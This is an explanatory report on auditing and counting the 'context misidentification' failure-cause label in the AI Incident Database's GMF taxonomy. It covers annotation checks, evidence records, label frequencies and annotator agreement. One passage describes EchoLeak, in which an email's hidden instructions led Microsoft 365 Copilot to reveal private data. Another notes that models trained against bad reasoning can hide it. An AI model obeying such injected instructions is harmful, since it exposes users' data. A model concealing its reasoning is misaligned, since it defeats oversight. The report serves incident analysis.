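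The MIT class, "Lack of capability or robustness", is broader still. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page describes systems that "fail to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions". This is closest to generalization failure because it concerns performance across conditions, and one event in Ningbo provides little evidence of that. The class also includes plain lack of ability, even when nothing in the environment contributed. It covers about a quarter of the incidents with MIT labels.

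Context misidentification is not just a narrower version of either class. An AI agent can misread what its user wants and delete the wrong files even in an ordinary environment. CSET's "Specification" would describe that failure better than "Robustness", so a researcher who looked for misread contexts only under "Robustness" would miss many cases that concern a user's intent.

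## Checking an annotation and counting the label

Anyone can check a context misidentification label, because the AI Incident Database publishes annotators' snippets and comments along with their labels. The label's frequency is harder to determine, because most incidents have no GMF labels and the database's public page on the taxonomy gives no figure for it.

### Auditing one annotation

An auditor should first find the snippet in the report it came from and see who is speaking. The field names can be misleading because every kind of label on the AI Incident Database's GMF page has a snippet field named after it except known failures, whose field seems to be the one called "Snippets".

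The rationale comes next and should name the two situations the system confused. Annotators may omit it, since the page's instructions are to comment only "if needed". The confidence level should match the rationale, so the label should not be "known" if the annotator wrote that a system "may have" misread a scene.

The auditor then has to decide whether the report shows a misread context or only a bad outcome. One way is to remove the harm from the report and check whether any evidence about the cause remains. In March 2026, delivery robots from two companies crashed into bus shelters in Chicago two days apart. In Atherton's list of new incidents, the title for the Serve Robotics robot includes the phrase "after failing to detect glass", while the title for the Coco robot mentions only the crash. With the crash removed, only the first title still contains a claim about the cause, and that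 claim concerns a missed object, not a misread context. Two robots can hit the same kind of shelter for different reasons, so an annotator who retrieves the first incident as a precedent could be wrong to copy its cause to the second.

Incident 1547 on the same list is a better candidate. Waymo robotaxis reportedly entered closed freeway construction zones in Arizona and California. Their behavior would have been right on an open freeway, so a potential label is defensible. For a known label, the auditor would want evidence that the cars' software classified the road as open, because it might instead have detected the closure too late to avoid it.

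### Records that would settle the cause

News reports seldom contain that kind of evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* lists the records that investigators would need. It sorts the causes they could find into system factors (such as training data), contextual factors (such as a web page with hidden instructions) and cognitive errors. Cognitive errors are flaws in how an agent observes its inputs, understands them, decides what to do or carries out the decision. The framework puts misinterpreted information under understanding and misinterpreted intentions under decision-making. Context misidentification covers both, so an investigator with good records could classify a failure more precisely than the label does.

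| Record | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| Inputs, such as images, prompts and web pages | What the situation was, and whether the system had enough information to recognize it |
| Activity logs | What the system did at each step, and when |
| System version and settings | Whether the same system makes the same mistake again |
| Reasoning trace, the text an agent writes while working out what to do | Whether the agent described the wrong situation or the wrong request |

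The framework lists user prompts only as evidence of contextual factors, but an investigator needs both the prompt and the trace to show that an agent misread a request. Even then, the trace is not conclusive, because the reasoning a model writes down doesn't always match the process that produced its answer, and training that penalizes bad reasoning can lead a model to hide it.

A vulnerability called EchoLeak let an attacker send an email with hidden instructions that made Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, reveal private data. This would be context misidentification if Copilot mistook the hidden commands for a trusted user's request, but not if it identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The public advisories don't contain enough information to tell which happened. According to the framework, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning traces.

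Such records can disappear quickly. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some business customers had agreements under which it stored none. Incidents often enter the database much later. The batch that Atherton describes, from May to July 2026, includes a wrongful arrest from 2021.

### How many incidents have the label

Pittaras and McGregor's trial batch of 41 incidents made up 12.40% of the database at the time. Going by the averages per incident, the batch had about 304 labels, 48.68% of them known and 51.32% potential, and about 155 were failure causes.

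Paeth and colleagues report that by 2024 the number of incidents with GMF labels had risen to 188, out of more than 750. Since then, the database appears to have grown much faster than its annotations. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of 1,366 incidents in March 2026, taken from MIT's incident tracker. The GMF page gives no current total for labeled incidents, but if it is still near 188, coverage has fallen from about 25% to about 14%. Annotators may have labeled more incidents between 2024 and November 2025, but apparently few or none in the months after that.

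The GMF page doesn't give a count for context misidentification either, but its lists of the most frequent failure causes provide an upper limit. In July 2026 the five most frequent known causes ranged from "Generalization Failure", with 68 incidents, to "Misinformation Generation Hazard", with 36. The five most frequent potential causes ranged from "Limited Dataset", with 26, to "Underfitting", with 15. Context misidentification is in neither list, so at most 36 incidents have it as a known cause and at most 15 as a potential one, though the true numbers could be far lower.

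They could also be substantial, because a large share of failure labels probably lies outside the two lists. At the trial's average of 3.78 failure causes per incident, 188 incidents would have about 710 causes. The ten entries on the page total 342, so about half of all failure labels would be for less common causes.

A researcher can get the exact number by filtering incidents in the database's Discover application or downloading a snapshot of the data. The count should cover incidents rather than reports, separate known labels from potential ones, and include the snapshot date. Searching for similar names can also help. The founding paper's worked example uses "Limited Training Data", while the current page lists "Limited Dataset", so annotators may have renamed a tag or created two for the same thing.

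### Why the count is not a rate

Suppose that AI systems misread their context M times in some period. Leaving aside labels that annotators assign by mistake, the label's count is

> M × r × a × s

Here r is the share of those mistakes that reach the database, a is the share of the resulting incidents that annotators process with GMF, and s is the share of those that get the label. These shares differ between kinds of system, so the count doesn't reliably show which kinds misread context most often. Suppose chatbots misread context ten times as often as street cameras, but each chatbot mistake is a hundred times less likely to make the news and enter the database, because the user just rephrases the question. If a and s were the same for both, the count for chatbots would be a tenth of the count for cameras.

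The share that reaches the database depends on journalists and editors. The batch from May to July 2026 has a cluster of incidents from Kosovo partly because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there and worked backward through the local coverage. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harms occur.

*The Agent Incident Registry*, a catalog of 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents, illustrates how much the choice of sources can matter. Of the 336 recorded events in which a generative AI system acted, 24% caused actual harm. When the researchers excluded the ten websites that supplied the most records, the share rose to 40%. They also note that a catalog of disclosures can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because it doesn't include the number of agents in use.

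The share of incidents that annotators process also varies by type of system. "Visual Object Detection" is a known technology in 74 incidents and a potential one in 22. If no incident is in both groups, the total is 96, about half of 188. Vision is less common in the database as a whole. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) classified all 874 incidents they downloaded in January 2025 and found computer vision in 43.0% and language processing in 38.1%.

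Of the 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026, Atherton places 64 under scams, political influence operations or synthetic sexual imagery, and only 18 under robots, vehicles and other physical systems. In many of the 64, the system did what its user wanted, so a label for technical failure may not apply. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) likewise found that problems with how people used the systems caused most of 499 reported incidents. The GMF counts therefore represent cars and cameras better than the systems in these newer incidents.

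The share of incidents with the label depends on which tags existed when an annotator reached each incident. If "context misidentification" didn't exist until after the first batch, its absence from an early incident doesn't mean that an annotator rejected it.

### Agreement between annotators

Pittaras and McGregor report no figure for how often annotators agree, and nobody appears to have published one for GMF since. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

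> κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which two annotators agree, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means only as much agreement as chance would produce.

Correcting for chance agreement matters for rare labels. Suppose two annotators each assign context misidentification to 10 of 100 incidents, with 5 in common. They agree on 90 incidents, counting the 85 that neither labeled. But they would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44. Even if they had no labeled incidents in common, they would agree on 80.

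Gao and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.71, generally considered good, when two of them sorted incidents from the database into types of failure. GMF annotators would probably reach a lower kappa with context misidentification. Gao's team used a few broad categories of their own, and reached that agreement only after two rounds of 50 incidents with discussion. One category, the reliability and robustness of the model, covered half of all incidents. Most misread contexts would presumably fall into it, along with many other failures.

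A smaller, newer test found lower agreement. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified 10 incidents from the database. Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act. With only 10 incidents, both figures are very uncertain.

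The same pilot suggests that better definitions would help. Language models did poorly at judging the EU risk level until the researchers added five clarifications to the instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 then agreed with the reviewers' consensus at least as closely as the two reviewers had agreed with each other. The clarifications came from studying errors on the same 10 incidents, though, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones.

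Measuring agreement on GMF labels would require annotators who can't see each other's work. A second reviewer checked every record in the agent registry, but the registry's creators published no agreement figure because that reviewer could see the existing labels. GMF's procedure has the same problem because annotators see the labels on similar incidents, and Pittaras and McGregor planned to show them other people's labels on the same incident too.

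### The case for open and uncertain labels

Krawczyk and colleagues call the database's taxonomy fields underused and inconsistently filled in. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that no taxonomy covers the full database, that categories overlap, and that a fixed list goes out of date. Under a list of technologies written before the transformer, for example, most incidents would now be classed as "other".

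GMF's open list is a reasonable answer to the last problem, because annotators can add a cause when they meet one. But counts from different years are then no longer comparable unless somebody rechecks the old incidents. Sidhu and colleagues see this tension as an open problem for all incident taxonomies. They are less concerned about having several taxonomies at once, since each is used to answer a different question.

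*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* raises the more basic objection that public reports can't establish precise causes. Its example is a chatbot that insulted minority groups, which the database attributes to "distributional bias". With more information, an investigator might find that the fault lay in the instructions given to the people who rated the chatbot's answers. Paeth and colleagues reply that uncertainty has not stopped incident reporting in aviation or cybersecurity, and that GMF at least records the uncertainty. This seems right as a defense of potential labels, but it is a weaker defense of known ones, because annotators can be confident and still lack the records that would show them wrong.

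Pittaras and McGregor also treat disagreement between annotators as a useful sign that an incident is opaque and hard to diagnose. This holds only if annotators mean the same thing by a label. Two annotators could agree completely about how the Tesla mistook the moon for a traffic light and still disagree about whether the moon's surroundings count as "context".

The AI Incident Database's May 2025 criteria for new taxonomies are a useful test here, although GMF did not have to meet them. The criteria come from a policy on a staging copy of the website, where developers try out changes, so any live version may differ.

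| Criterion | How context misidentification does |
|---|---|
| Fits incidents in the database | Well, as the Ningbo case shows |
| Has a documented method behind it | Partly: the founding paper explains GMF but not this label |
| Has a definition that can settle disputes | Poorly: there is no public definition |
| Describes incidents without blaming a party | Well: it names a mistake, not a culprit |
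| Preferably covers all applicable incidents, including new ones | Poorly, if coverage is near 14% |
| Has a unique identifier | Unclear: the GMF page shows only the names of labels |

A sentence or two would supply the missing definition. Labeling the remaining incidents would take longer, but perhaps not very long. If 188 of 1,366 incidents have GMF labels, 1,178 do not. Annotating them all would take about 60 to 100 hours at the trial's rate of 3 to 5 minutes per incident. If annotators also had to create labels, which takes the total to 20 to 30 minutes per incident, it would take about 400 to 600 hours.
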